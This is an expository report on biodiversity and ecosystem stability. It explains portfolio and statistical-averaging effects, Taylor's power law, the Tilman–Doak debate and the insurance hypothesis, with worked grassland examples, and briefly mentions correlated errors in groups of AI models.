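# Biodiversity and the stability of ecosystems: experiments, insurance and portfolio effects, and what they imply for groups of AI models

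## Why a total can vary less than its parts

The diversity–stability hypothesis in ecology holds that a community with many species fluctuates less than a community with few. Ecologists have tested it most often on grassland, where it predicts that a field with many plant species will yield a steadier total weight of vegetation (its biomass) from year to year than a field with one. The prediction is usually right. Thibaut, Connolly and He (2012) reviewed two decades of experiments in *Understanding diversity–stability relationships* and judged the effect "overwhelmingly present", though its strength varied a good deal and some communities showed the opposite. The dispute is mostly about why the effect occurs. Part of it follows from the way fluctuations add up, and would appear in any total whose parts do not all move together.

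The idea is older than the experiments. The English ecologist Charles Elton argued in *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958) that the balance of simple communities is "more easily upset than that of richer ones", by which he meant that their populations swing more violently and that foreign species invade them more readily. He had six kinds of evidence:

- Mathematical models of one predator and one prey oscillate without any shock from outside.
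- In laboratory cultures with one predator and one prey, one or both species tended to die out.
- Small islands, with few native species, seemed especially vulnerable to invaders.
- Pest outbreaks came mostly on cultivated land.
- A visiting forester told him, politely, that the tropical forests he and two colleagues looked after did not have insect outbreaks.
- In Nova Scotia, apple growers changed a fungicide, and scale insects multiplied enormously, because the new spray spared them and still killed their enemies.

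Elton warned that such a short summary could introduce a point of view but not prove it, and later work has weakened some of the evidence. In *Foreword to Chapter Eight*, written for a new edition of the book, Simberloff and Ricciardi (2020) note that Robert May showed in 1973 that complexity made model food webs less stable on average, and that Elton later gave up the claim about tropical outbreaks. In *Elton Revisited*, Levine and D'Antonio (1999) add that he did not clearly distinguish how easily a newcomer establishes itself from how much damage it does afterwards.

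Elton's subject was also different, since outbreaks and invasions concern single species rather than totals. A total can stay steady while its parts change. Different grasses may dominate a meadow each year, for example, while the hay crop barely changes. *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity* (Tilman, 1999) lists three meanings that ecologists have given to stability: resistance to a disturbance, the rate of recovery after it, and constancy over time. Here, "stability" on its own means the constancy of a total over time.

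### Measuring steadiness

A hypothetical grass yields 120, 80, 120 and 80 grams per square metre in four successive years. Its mean yield is 100 grams. Each year's yield differs from the mean by 20 grams, so the variance, the average of the squared differences, is 400. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 20, and has the same units as the yield.

A standard deviation of 20 grams is small for a crop with a mean yield of 1,000 grams but large for one with a mean of 25. Ecologists therefore divide the standard deviation by the mean to get the coefficient of variation (CV), which is 0.2 for this grass. Temporal stability is the inverse, the mean divided by the standard deviation. It is 5 for this grass, and a higher value means a steadier yield.

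Two more quantities, the covariance and the correlation, describe how two species vary together. The covariance is the average, over the years, of the product of the two species' departures from their own means. It is positive if their good years tend to coincide and negative if one species tends to do well when the other does badly. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. It has no units and always lies between −1 and 1.

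### The variance of a sum

Now sow a second grass beside the first, with the same mean and the same variance. In any year the total departs from its own mean by a + b, where a and b are the departures of the two grasses. The square of that is a² + b² + 2ab. Averaging over the years turns a² and b² into the two variances and ab into the covariance, so the variance of the total is the sum of the two variances plus twice the covariance. The second grass can behave in very different ways:

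| Yields of the second grass | Covariance | Variance of the total | CV of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 80, 120, 80 (in step with the first) | 400 | 1,600 | 0.20 |
| 120, 120, 80, 80 (unrelated to the first) | 0 | 800 | 0.14 |
| 80, 120, 80, 120 (opposed to the first) | −400 | 0 | 0 |

Each grass has a CV of 0.2 in every row, and only the timing of the good and bad years differs. Adding a second grass that moves in step with the first doubles the total yield but leaves its CV unchanged. Adding one that varies independently lowers the CV, because a good year for one grass sometimes coincides with a bad year for the other. This is the simplest case of the portfolio effect, in which a total varies proportionally less than its parts because the parts do not move together.

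The same expansion works for any number of species:

Var(X₁ + … + Xₙ) = sum of the n variances + 2 × sum of the covariances of all pairs

With sixteen species, the variance of the total is the sum of 16 variances and 240 covariances, because each of the 120 pairs counts twice. Covariances make up a larger share of the terms as the number of parts grows, so co-movement matters more, even where each covariance is small.

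To see how much more, suppose that all n parts have the same standard deviation s and that every pair has the same correlation r. Each covariance is then rs². The variances add up to ns² and the covariances to n(n − 1)rs². The average of the parts is the total divided by n, so its variance is the total's variance divided by n²:

Variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

(The total and the average have the same CV, because dividing by n shrinks the mean and standard deviation by the same factor.) The second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero as n grows, while the first does not depend on n. When r is positive, each part's fluctuations can be read as the sum of a shared piece, with variance rs², and a private piece, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging cancels the private pieces and leaves the shared piece unchanged.

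If sixteen unrelated parts each have a standard deviation of s, the standard deviation of their average is a quarter of s. If each pair of parts has a correlation of 0.3, which most people would call modest, it falls only to 0.59s, and adding more parts cannot bring it below 0.55s. The table gives the standard deviation of the average as a fraction of s.

| Number of parts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 |
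|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Negative correlations would make the total vary less than in any of these columns, but the parts of a large group cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with each other. If two species always move in opposite directions, a third that moves against the first must move with the second. If every pair among n parts has the same correlation, it cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.07 for sixteen species.

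Real communities don't have the equal parts that the formula assumes, so some correlations affect the total more than others. Thibaut and colleagues point out that two communities with the same mean correlation can differ considerably in how much their species fluctuate together. Suppose three species have standard deviations of 10, 10 and 1, and one pair has a correlation of 0.6 while the other pairs have none. The mean correlation is 0.2 whichever pair is correlated, but the total has a standard deviation of about 17.9 if the pair is the two more variable species, and about 14.6 if it is one of them and the least variable species. The formula also takes s as given, but species that share a field each get less of it as their number rises, and how their variance changes with their abundance is a separate question.

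### The effective number of parts

There is a handier way to express the limit. Ask how many fully independent parts would give an average just as steady as the n correlated ones. The average of m independent parts has variance s²/m. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for m gives

Effective number = n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

Sixteen parts with a correlation of 0.3 reduce a total's relative variability about as much as 2.9 independent parts would. Adding more parts with the same correlation, r, never raises that number above 1/r, or about 3.3.

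This way of counting also applies to experts and forecasts, where the fluctuations are errors of estimation. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on precision can be surprisingly tight. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, considered adding an expert whose opinions correlate with those of the existing experts, and wrote that the newcomer usually adds "very little". At a correlation of 0.3, adding a second expert raises the effective number of independent experts by 0.54, while adding a seventeenth raises it by 0.02.

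Adding parts can make a total steadier, but choosing less correlated parts can help much more. Sixteen parts with a correlation of r = 0.3 have an effective number of 2.9. Doubling the parts to thirty-two raises it only to 3.1, while keeping sixteen and lowering the correlation to 0.1 raises it to 6.4.

### Portfolios

The same arithmetic had appeared earlier in finance, in Harry Markowitz's *Portfolio Selection* (1952). Markowitz first rejected the rule that an investor should maximise expected return, because it never favours diversification and puts all the money in the security with the highest expected return. He then considered a rule under which the investor spreads funds among all the securities with the highest expected return and relies on the law of large numbers to bring the actual yield close to the expected one. He argued that returns from securities are too strongly correlated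 for this to work: "Diversification cannot eliminate all variance." He instead treated expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable, and calculated a portfolio's variance from the variances and covariances of its holdings.

The number of holdings is therefore a poor guide to diversification. Markowitz thought a portfolio of sixty different railway securities was less well diversified than one of the same size that also held utilities, mines and manufacturers, because firms in one industry are more likely to do badly at the same time. He returned to the point in *Markowitz Revisited* (1976) under the name "law of the average covariance". If an investor puts an equal share into each of n securities, the variance of the portfolio is the average variance divided by n, plus (1 − 1/n) times the average covariance. As n grows, the portfolio's variance approaches the average covariance.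 This version holds even when variances and correlations differ among the securities.

In 1998, Tilman and his colleagues borrowed the term "portfolio effect" from finance to describe how a community's total becomes steadier when its species fluctuate independently. Other ecologists call this statistical averaging. Thibaut and colleagues use "portfolio effect" for the tendency of more diverse communities to have steadier totals, whatever the cause, and consider this closer to the financial usage. This report uses the broader sense.

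The analogy is inexact because an investor in Markowitz's model fixes the share of each holding, whereas the shares of species in a meadow change as plants compete for water, light and nutrients. One species can grow because another declines, so some of the covariance between them comes from the species themselves rather than from the weather. Schindler, Armstrong and Reed (2015), in *The portfolio concept in ecology and evolution*, observe that the components of biological systems often correlate weakly or negatively. On the arithmetic alone, fluctuations should therefore average out more in ecosystems than in a portfolio of railway stocks.

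A correlation is an average over years, and the same value can carry different risks for anyone who depends on the total. Suppose that sixteen species in a meadow fluctuate independently around a mean of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, except that one year in twenty brings a drought that takes a further 30 off every species. Over a long record, the correlation between any two species is about 0.3. A mild influence that all the species share every year could produce the same correlation. In years without a drought, the average of the sixteen species has a standard deviation of only 2.5, but a drought still lowers that average by the full 30, the same loss a single species would suffer.

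The reliability of the whole therefore depends on whether its parts differ in ways that matter when conditions turn bad. Having many parts, or parts that are weakly correlated in ordinary times, doesn't guarantee this. Researchers now ask the same question about AI models, because combining several models' answers helps little when they all make the same mistake.

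## Statistical averaging and how variance scales with abundance

By the late 1990s, several field studies had found that plots with more plant species varied less from year to year. Doak, Bigger and colleagues (1998), in *The statistical inevitability of stability-diversity relationships in community ecology*, pointed out that most such studies measured stability by how much a total, such as biomass, varied over time. They argued that such a total will "essentially always" become steadier as the number of species rises, because the fluctuations of the species partly average out. This averaging does not require the species to compete or interact strongly in any other way.

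Suppose a field sown with one grass yields 400 grams per square metre on average, with a standard deviation of 80 grams and so a CV of 0.2. The same field is then sown with sixteen grasses, each of which yields 25 grams on average and still has a CV of 0.2. Each grass has a standard deviation of 5 grams and a variance of 25. If the grasses fluctuate independently, their variances add up to 400, so the total yield has a standard deviation of 20 grams and a CV of 0.05. The mixed field is four times as steady as the single-grass field, even though no grass affects another's fluctuations.

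The result survives unequal abundances and a good deal of shared weather. Suppose that all the species have the same CV, that every pair has the same correlation r, and that species i makes up a share pᵢ of the total. Then

CV of the total = CV of one species × √[r + (1 − r)Σpᵢ²]

The sum of the squared shares is below 1 whenever the field holds more than one species, so the total has a lower CV than a single species unless r is 1. The CV falls less when one species dominates. If one of sixteen independent species supplies 70% of the biomass and the others 2% each, the CV falls only to 0.70 of its single-species value, compared with 0.25 when all are equally abundant. A newcomer that takes over a plot can raise the sum of the squared shares, but this is an exception to the general trend.

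Because of averaging, total biomass should be steadier in plots with more species even if the plants have no effect on each other, so finding this pattern is not by itself evidence that interactions steady the total. Doak and colleagues fitted a simple simulation to the Minnesota grassland that David Tilman had been studying, and concluded that averaging might explain a substantial part of the correlation there. They proposed that ecologists use averaging as a baseline, then add the effects of interactions and test them.

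### The reply from Minnesota

Tilman, Lehman and Bristow replied the same year, in *Diversity–Stability Relationships* (1998), that the result is not inevitable because it depends on an assumption about variance. Doak's group had assumed that variance rises with the square of mean abundance. In the example above, each grass kept its CV of 0.2 when its mean fell from 400 grams to 25, so its standard deviation fell by a factor of 16 and its variance by a factor of 256, the square of 16.

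The assumption holds exactly for a change of units, such as from acres to hectares, but not necessarily for a grass that becomes scarcer because its neighbours take some of the water and light. Tilman notes that such interactions affect how variance changes with abundance. If individuals come and go independently at random (a Poisson process), the variance of a population equals its mean. Reducing the mean 16-fold then reduces the variance only 16-fold and the standard deviation only 4-fold, so the smaller population fluctuates more relative to its size.

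Tilman, Lehman and Bristow therefore let the variance of a species' abundance equal c·m^z, where m is its mean abundance, c is a constant and z is the mean–variance exponent. Suppose k species fluctuate independently and have equal mean abundances that add up to a fixed total M.

1. Each species has a mean of M/k and a variance of c(M/k)^z.
2. The k variances add up to k·c(M/k)^z, which equals c·M^z·k^(1−z).
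3. The standard deviation of the total is the square root of that, √c·M^(z/2)·k^((1−z)/2).
4. Dividing by the mean, M, gives CV(k) = √c·M^(z/2−1)·k^((1−z)/2).
5. For one species the factor in k is 1, so dividing CV(k) by CV(1) leaves

CV(k)/CV(1) = k^((1−z)/2)

The table shows the results for sixteen species. Its last column gives each species' CV in the mixture divided by its CV when grown alone, which is k^(1−z/2).

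| z | CV of the total, relative to a monoculture | CV of each species, relative to a monoculture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1.38 | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| 1.22 | 0.74 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.32 | 5.3 |

At z = 2, the total abundance of sixteen species is four times as steady as that of one. At z = 1, the two are equally variable, and when z is below 1, the total becomes less steady as species are added.

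The three ecologists estimated z at 1.22 for all species and about 1.38 for the eight most common in the grassland plots at Cedar Creek, the Minnesota reserve where Tilman worked. (A later sown experiment there gave 1.60.) On these figures, averaging steadies the total, but far less than the square rule implies. Halving the CV takes 4 species at z = 2, about 38 at z = 1.38 and about 545 at z = 1.22.

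In every row of the table, the total's CV is a quarter of each species' CV, because that ratio depends only on the number of species and their independence. An ecologist who compares a mixed plot with its own species will therefore find averaging at work whatever the value of z. A farmer choosing between the mixture and a monoculture needs to know which is steadier, and that does depend on z. At z = 1, each of the sixteen grasses has a mean of 25 grams and a variance of 400, so its standard deviation is 20 grams and its CV is 0.8. The variances add up to 6,400, which gives the total a standard deviation of 80 grams and a CV of 0.2. This is a quarter of the CV of each grass in the mixture, but the same as the CV of the field sown with one grass.

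Correlation between species does more damage when z is low. If every pair has the correlation r, the ratio of the two CVs becomes

CV(k)/CV(1) = √{k^(1−z)·[1 + (k − 1)r]}

At z = 2, sixteen species lose their stability advantage over one only when the correlation r reaches 1. That threshold falls to 0.12 at z = 1.38 and to about 0.06 at z = 1.22. Thibaut and colleagues show that a total can also become steadier with the first few species and then less steady as more are added, so "inevitability" was too strong a word. For example, when z = 1.5 and r = 0.1, the formula gives the lowest CV at nine species, and a community of 81 is as variable as a monoculture.

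### Taylor's power law

The relation between variance and mean in this argument is Taylor's power law, variance = c·m^z, where m is the mean. *Inferring the parameters of Taylor's law in ecology* (Truquet, Cohen and Doukhan, 2024) reports that L. R. Taylor made the law widely known in 1961, at least twenty years after others had found it, and that thousands of papers have since studied it. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, log variance = log c + z·log m, so ecologists plot the log variance of many populations against the log mean and take the slope as z. Each mean and variance can come from many sites at one time, which is the spatial form of the law, or from many times at one site, which is the temporal form. The argument about steadiness depends on the temporal form.

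Most published values of z lie between 1 and 2. Tilman cites work on British insects in which year-to-year variance gave an average z of 1.8 for 97 aphid species and 1.5 for 263 moth species. But we may learn little about ecology from values in this range. Xiao, Locey and White (2014), in *A process-independent explanation for the general form of Taylor's Law*, showed that most possible ways to distribute individuals among sites or censuses produce a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2. *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) also derives the law from variation between samples. The 2014 approach did not predict the exact exponent well, so the exponent may still contain ecological information. The exact value matters for averaging, because exponents of 1.2 and 1.8 imply very different benefits.

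The exponent is hard to estimate. Giometto, Formentin and colleagues (2014), in *Sample and population exponents of generalized Taylor's law*, studied model populations that multiply each year by a factor that depends on the state of the environment. Rare runs of good years can strongly affect the true mean and variance, but a limited set of replicates will probably include none. The fitted exponent then ends up near 2 whatever its true value, and the number of replicates needed to avoid this grows exponentially with the length of the study. Records of forest trees and Dutch ground beetles matched this prediction. The result concerns variance among replicates rather than among years, so it doesn't apply directly to the Cedar Creek estimates, but it does mean that a fitted exponent of 2 is weak support for the assumption Doak's group made. *Macroecological laws describe variation and diversity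 in microbial communities* reports an exponent of 2 for microbes and warns that sampling bias can produce it.

Truquet and his co-authors proved that the usual least-squares fit for the exponent can give confidence intervals centred in the wrong place when the number of sites and the number of years are comparable. In their simulations, the estimated exponent was less accurate when the data had many zero counts or frequent extreme values. Zeros are common in ecological data because a small sample often misses a scarce species. This kind of sampling noise is roughly Poisson, with an exponent of 1, which may partly explain why the Cedar Creek exponent is lower for all species than for the eight most common.

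A slope fitted across species also compares common species with rare ones, whereas the derivation depends on how the variance of one species changes when its neighbours make it scarcer. The two relationships agree if all species follow the same line. Thibaut and colleagues cite a study of alpine meadows in which a single exponent explained over 90% of the differences in variance, but also one of herbaceous plants in which the exponent varied nearly fourfold among species. They add that a growing number of studies report exponents above 2. The rule that any z above 1 means diversity steadies the total holds only under simplifying assumptions, such as equal abundances and independent fluctuations, though some field studies have treated such values as evidence of that effect.

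### Averaging, covariance and overyielding

In his 1999 paper, Tilman described averaging and two other effects through which diversity can change a total's CV. They act on the summed variances, the summed covariances and the mean, respectively. He used "portfolio effect" in its narrower, statistical sense, for a fall in the summed variances. A "covariance effect" occurs when the summed covariances become more negative as diversity rises. Overyielding occurs when a mixture produces more than expected from its species' yields when grown alone. The higher mean lowers the CV unless the standard deviation rises as fast.

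To include overyielding, Tilman let each species have a mean of M/k^x instead of M/k. If x is below 1, each species loses less than its proportional share when others join it, and the total grows with k. If the species still vary independently, the ratio of the mixture's CV to the monoculture's is k^((2x − xz − 1)/2). With x = 0.75, sixteen species yield twice as much as one, and at z = 1.22 their CV is 0.56 of the monoculture's, compared with 0.74 without overyielding. With x = 0.5, diversity lowers the CV of the total at any positive z. Diversity can therefore have a strong stabilizing effect even when z is modest, if mixtures also yield more.

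Tilman then measured the summed variances and covariances of species in 207 Cedar Creek plots across four fields. The summed variances fell as diversity rose in all four fields. The summed covariances averaged −6,086, against summed variances of 30,352, so the net variance was about a fifth lower than if the species had fluctuated independently, and the standard deviation only about a tenth lower. The covariances didn't explain why richer plots were steadier, because they became more negative with diversity in one field and less negative in the other three. Tilman concluded that the portfolio effect was the stronger cause, as Doak's group had suggested. The two groups still disagreed about whether averaging must always steady a total, but they disagreed much less about the Cedar Creek results.

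### Whether the sums separate statistics from biology

Thibaut and colleagues report a "broad consensus" that it is wrong to treat the summed variances as the statistical part of the effect and the summed covariances as the biological part, because biological interactions change both sums.

If two grasses fluctuate independently, each with a biomass variance of 100, their total biomass has a variance of 200. Competition might also shift biomass between them, so that in any year one gains what the other loses. If the amount shifted has a variance of 200 and is unrelated to the original fluctuations, each grass now has a variance of 300. The covariance between them is −200 and enters the sum twice, so the total's variance is 600 − 400, which is still 200. The negative covariance only cancels the 400 units of variance that competition added to the separate grasses, so it does not show that competition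 made the total more stable.

Loreau and de Mazancourt (2013), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability*, found the same kind of offset in a model of competing species that differ only in how they respond to the environment. Stronger competition often makes the populations more variable but less synchronous, and these two changes cancel in the total biomass. Competition also lowers mean total biomass, which makes the community more exposed to random births and deaths of individuals. Overall, competition makes total biomass less steady in the model. Ives, Gross and Klug, in *Stability and variability in competitive communities* (1999), had already reported that neither competition nor the number of species in itself affects variability at the community level. In their analysis, diversity can help by adding species that respond differently to the environment.

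A more recent method separates the effects by multiplication. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Biodiversity stabilizes plant communities through statistical-averaging effects rather than compensatory dynamics*, wrote the stability of a community as

community stability = population stability × averaging effect × compensatory effect

Population stability is an average over the species, weighted by abundance. The averaging effect is the gain in stability the community would have over that average if its species kept their own variances but fluctuated independently. The compensatory effect accounts for any remaining difference, and exceeds 1 when the species offset each other's fluctuations more than independent species would. Across nine long-term grassland surveys in the United States, richer sites had steadier totals and a larger averaging effect. Compensation also helped steady the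 totals, but neither the compensatory effect nor population stability showed a significant trend with richness.

Zhao and colleagues also analysed two experiments at Cedar Creek in which researchers had set the number of species. In BigBio, plots with more species were steadier, mainly through averaging. In BioCON, the averaging effect again rose with the number of species, but the separate populations became less stable and the stability of the total showed no significant trend. The averaging effect can rise without the total becoming steadier because, for k equal species, it is always √k, even at z = 1, where the extra species bring no benefit over a monoculture.

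The objection about competition also applies to their split. In the example of the two grasses, competition would raise the compensatory effect by a factor of 1.73 and lower population stability by the same factor. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their terms may be related, and that the averaging effect depends on how evenly variance is spread among the species, which is partly biological. The labels are unsettled too. *Ecological determinants of stability in dryland plant communities* (2026) counts averaging as a form of compensatory dynamics, whereas Zhao and colleagues contrast the two.

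### What a statistical benefit is worth

The stability that comes from statistical averaging is a real benefit, not an artefact of measurement. A livestock farmer whose hay crop has a CV of 0.15 instead of 0.2 faces fewer bad winters, whether the grasses compensate for each other or merely fluctuate independently. "Statistical" describes how the fluctuations combine, and this independence usually has biological causes.

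How far the benefit extends depends on its cause. Zhao and colleagues suggest that averaging was so strong in their data partly because the plots were small. A small plot holds few plants of each species, so chance births and deaths make the species fluctuate independently. Over a whole farm, much of this noise would average out even with a single grass species, leaving less for extra species to remove. Most of the remaining variation comes from weather, which affects every species at once, and a mixture can reduce that variation only if its species respond to the weather differently.

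## The insurance hypothesis: species that respond differently to the same conditions

A dry summer may halve the growth of one grass and barely slow another, while a third may grow faster once its neighbours wilt. The insurance hypothesis holds that such differences protect a community's output, because some species keep growing when others fail. The idea was mostly intuitive until Yachi and Loreau built a mathematical model of it in *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment* (1999). They found that in a changing environment, diversity can reduce the variance of productivity over time, which they called the buffering effect, and raise its mean, which they called the performance-enhancing effect.

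### How the model works

The model concerns species with a similar role, such as the grasses in a meadow. Each species has a productivity between 0 and 1 that changes at random from year to year as conditions change. Yachi and Loreau drew n species at random from a larger pool, calculated the whole community's productivity each year, and took its mean and variance over time. They averaged these results over many draws to show the effect of the number of species rather than which species were drawn.

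The community's productivity depends on how the species share the field. Yachi and Loreau considered two extremes:

- **Equivalence:** the community's productivity is the average of its species' productivities. A species counts for the same share in good years and bad.
- **Dominance:** the community's productivity is that of whichever species is most productive at the time, because it outcompetes the rest.

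They expected real communities to lie between the two. Grassland may be closer to dominance, since in competition experiments a mixture of two species often yielded about as much as the more productive species grown alone.

Two hypothetical grasses show the difference. One does best in wet years and the other in dry years, and wet and dry years are equally common. Yields are in grams per square metre.

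| | Wet year | Dry year | Mean | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-year grass alone | 140 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Dry-year grass alone | 80 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Half the field each, every year | 110 | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Better grass takes over each year | 140 | 120 | 130 | 10 | 0.08 |

With fixed shares, the mixture has the same mean as either grass but varies less than both, which is the buffering effect on its own. When the better grass takes over each year, the standard deviation is still 10 but the mean rises to 130, and the extra 30 grams are the performance-enhancing effect.

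Buffering requires only that the grasses respond differently, but a higher mean also requires the grass that does better in the current conditions to gain a larger share of the field. Yachi and Loreau thought that even a slight tendency to do so would raise the mean. If the better grass held 60% of the field each year instead of all of it, the mean would be 106.

In the model, the best species takes over in the same year that conditions favour it, but real plants need time to spread. Suppose wet and dry years alternate, and the grass that did best last year dominates this year. The field then yields 80 grams in wet years and 60 in dry ones. This yield is quite steady, but its mean of 70 is lower than either grass's mean alone. More generally, if this year's weather matches last year's with probability p, the mean is 70 + 60p. So a takeover that lags by a year raises the mean above 100 only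 if the weather is more likely to persist than to change.

### Why the benefits level off

Yachi and Loreau simulated a case in which species vary independently and each is equally likely to have any productivity between 0 and 1. Under dominance, the community's productivity falls below some level x only if all n species fall below x, which has probability xⁿ. The mean productivity is therefore

1 − ∫₀¹ xⁿ dx = n/(n + 1)

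and the variance is n/[(n + 1)²(n + 2)]. Under equivalence, the mean stays at one half and the variance is 1/(12n).

| Number of species | Mean, dominance | Standard deviation, dominance | Mean, equivalence | Standard deviation, equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
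| 16 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

Under dominance, a second species raises the mean by 0.17, while a tenth raises it by less than 0.01. An added species helps only in years when it outperforms every species already there, which happens one year in two for the second species and one year in ten for the tenth. The best of the first nine species is also usually close to the maximum, so the tenth has little room to improve on it.

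The strength of the insurance effects in the model depends on three things, including how the species combine and how asynchronous their responses are. If all the species respond identically, the community behaves like a single species however many it contains. If two species are perfectly opposed, so that one has productivity x whenever the other has 1 − x, the more productive species at any given time averages 0.75, compared with 0.67 for two independent species. It doesn't matter whether the asynchrony comes from physiology, from chance, or from one species growing after a competitor declines.

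The third is the detailed form of the responses, especially how widely each species' productivity varies. Suppose each species has a productivity of either 0 or 1 in any year, with even odds. Under dominance the community fails only when every species fails, so its mean productivity is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. Ten species bring it to 0.999, and an eleventh adds almost nothing. If instead each species stays near 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a bell-shaped distribution, the mean is about 0.58 with ten species and 0.62 with a hundred. Extra species keep raising the mean for longer in this case, but only slightly.

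Yachi and Loreau drew a warning for conservation from this. A community of highly variable species, which they thought more typical of temperate regions, could lose most of its species with little effect and then decline abruptly. In the example with even odds, cutting the number of species from a hundred to ten lowers mean productivity by about 0.001, while cutting it from ten to one halves mean productivity. They expected communities of steadier species, perhaps including some tropical ones, to decline more gradually.

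A species that is always less productive than another adds nothing under dominance, so the ranges of the species' responses have to overlap. A large potential for insurance also doesn't make a community reliable. *Ecological strategies shape the insurance potential of biodiversity* reports that communities of generalist bacteria, which tolerate a wide range of conditions, were more productive and more stable in fluctuating environments. Generalists cope well with change, so they have less need of other species to replace them.

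The model understates the effect of shared shocks. Under dominance, as species are added, mean productivity approaches 1 and the variance approaches zero even if the species' responses are positively correlated, as long as the correlation isn't perfect. This happens because Yachi and Loreau assumed, for simplicity, that any species can reach any productivity from 0 to 1 at any time, so a large enough pool always contains a species that is thriving. A severe drought may leave no such species. If one year in ten is so dry that no species can exceed 0.4, then even an unlimited number of species gives a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.18. Adding species doesn't help in those years unless the new ones tolerate drought better than any already present.

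### Whether the better species takes over

Species often replace each other as conditions change, but this doesn't always raise mean productivity. Isbell, Cowles and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying effects of biodiversity on ecosystem functioning across times and places*, point out that turnover has no systematic effect on productivity if species rise and fall by chance, and lowers it if the species that become dominant are less productive than those they replace. The lagging grasses above are an example of the second case.

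Isbell and colleagues devised a way to measure the effect. For each species in each year and place, they took the difference between its share of the biomass and the share expected from sowing, and multiplied it by the species' yield when grown alone. The sum over all species is positive if species tend to exceed their expected share when and where they are most productive. In the example of the two grasses, the prompt takeover gives +30 grams each year and the lagging takeover gives −30. The sum would also be positive if one species was always the most productive and always dominant, so they separated out the part that comes from changes over time.

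In an 18-year grassland experiment, these insurance effects made up 19% of the net biodiversity effect, a measure of overyielding. Most of that 19% came from changes over time. The better species tended to take over, but most of the benefit of growing species together had other causes. Places differed only in whether their plots received fertiliser, so the experiment was a limited test of whether differences between places matter.

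Bouvier, Venail and colleagues (2012), in *Contrasted Effects of Diversity and Immigration on Ecological Insurance*, found that more diverse communities of marine bacteria had both a higher mean and lower variability. They nonetheless described the evidence for ecological insurance as "scarce and controversial".

### Insurance across a landscape

Strong competition creates a problem for the hypothesis. If conditions at a site favour one species for long enough, it may drive out the others, leaving none to take over when conditions change. Loreau, Mouquet and Gonzalez (2003), in *Biodiversity as spatial insurance in heterogeneous landscapes*, proposed that replacements can come from other sites. They modelled a metacommunity, a set of local communities linked by dispersal, in which species compete for a resource at each site.

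The insurance effect depends strongly on the rate of dispersal. Without dispersal, each site keeps only the species that its past conditions favoured. At intermediate rates, new arrivals keep many species present at every site, so when conditions change, the species suited to the new conditions can expand as others decline. At very high rates, the landscape behaves like one well-mixed site. The species that does best on average across the landscape displaces the specialists, and the sites begin to fluctuate together.

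A simplified example shows why the benefit peaks in the middle. One valley is wet while another is dry, and their weather swaps every few decades. The example includes the two grasses from before and a third that yields 105 grams in any weather.

1. If no seeds travel between the valleys, each loses all but the grass best suited to its first spell of weather. After the swap, one valley drops from 140 grams to 60 and the other from 120 to 80, so both average 100.
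2. If a few seeds travel, the better specialist soon takes over after each swap, and both valleys average nearly 130.
3. If seeds mix completely, every grass effectively grows in both valleys at once. The specialists average 100 and the third grass 105, so the third grass takes over everywhere.

Complete mixing leaves both valleys with the same grass. Their yields stay steady in wet and dry weather, but a disease of that grass would strike both valleys at once.

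The link between coexistence and output may be weaker than this account suggests. *Species dispersal and the spatial insurance hypothesis*, a project summary from the Austrian research institute IIASA, describes simulations in which longer runs ended with fewer surviving species but almost the same productivity and stability. In such a model, extra species may persist without contributing much to either.

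Experimental results are mixed. The spatial hypothesis predicts that diversity helps more where conditions vary from place to place, because a larger set of species is more likely to include one suited to each place. *Effects of Algal Diversity on the Production of Biomass* describes a laboratory test with freshwater algae in which species richness had the same effect on biomass in uniform and varied environments.

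*From environmental heterogeneity to stability* offers a reason why field studies might miss the effect. It combined metacommunity simulations with an experiment on communities of seabed organisms to test whether differences in species composition between sites make biomass more even across those sites at one moment. In the simulations they did when the species' niches overlapped little or moderately, but the benefit appeared only after a statistical correction for how much conditions differed between sites. Sites with very different conditions tend to differ in both species and biomass. Without the correction, differences in species composition can therefore seem to have no effect on differences in biomass, or even to increase them, when they actually reduce them.

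*Environmental heterogeneity modulates the effect of plant diversity on the spatial variability*, a study of grassland biomass, notes that landscapes whose sites hold different species may be expected to vary more from site to site at any given time, and that this variation can make the landscape's total steadier from year to year. A farmer with one field and a government concerned about national harvests could therefore want different arrangements of the same species.

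### How far the word "insurance" fits

In ordinary insurance, someone pays a premium to pass a risk to someone else. Suppose a farmer who grows only the wet-year grass buys a policy that pays the equivalent of 80 grams in every dry year. The average payout is 40 grams a year, and the insurer charges 45 to cover its costs. The farmer is left with 95 grams every year, so the policy removes all the variation and lowers the mean by 5 grams.

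Sowing both grasses is diversification rather than insurance in the usual sense, because nobody else takes on the risk or owes the farmer anything if both grasses fail. The fixed mixture does not lower the average yield here, because the two grasses have the same mean. If the dry-year grass yielded 30 grams less in every year, the mixture would average 85 grams with a standard deviation of 10, compared with 100 and 40 for the wet-year grass alone. The lost 15 grams would resemble an insurance premium, although no insurer would receive it.

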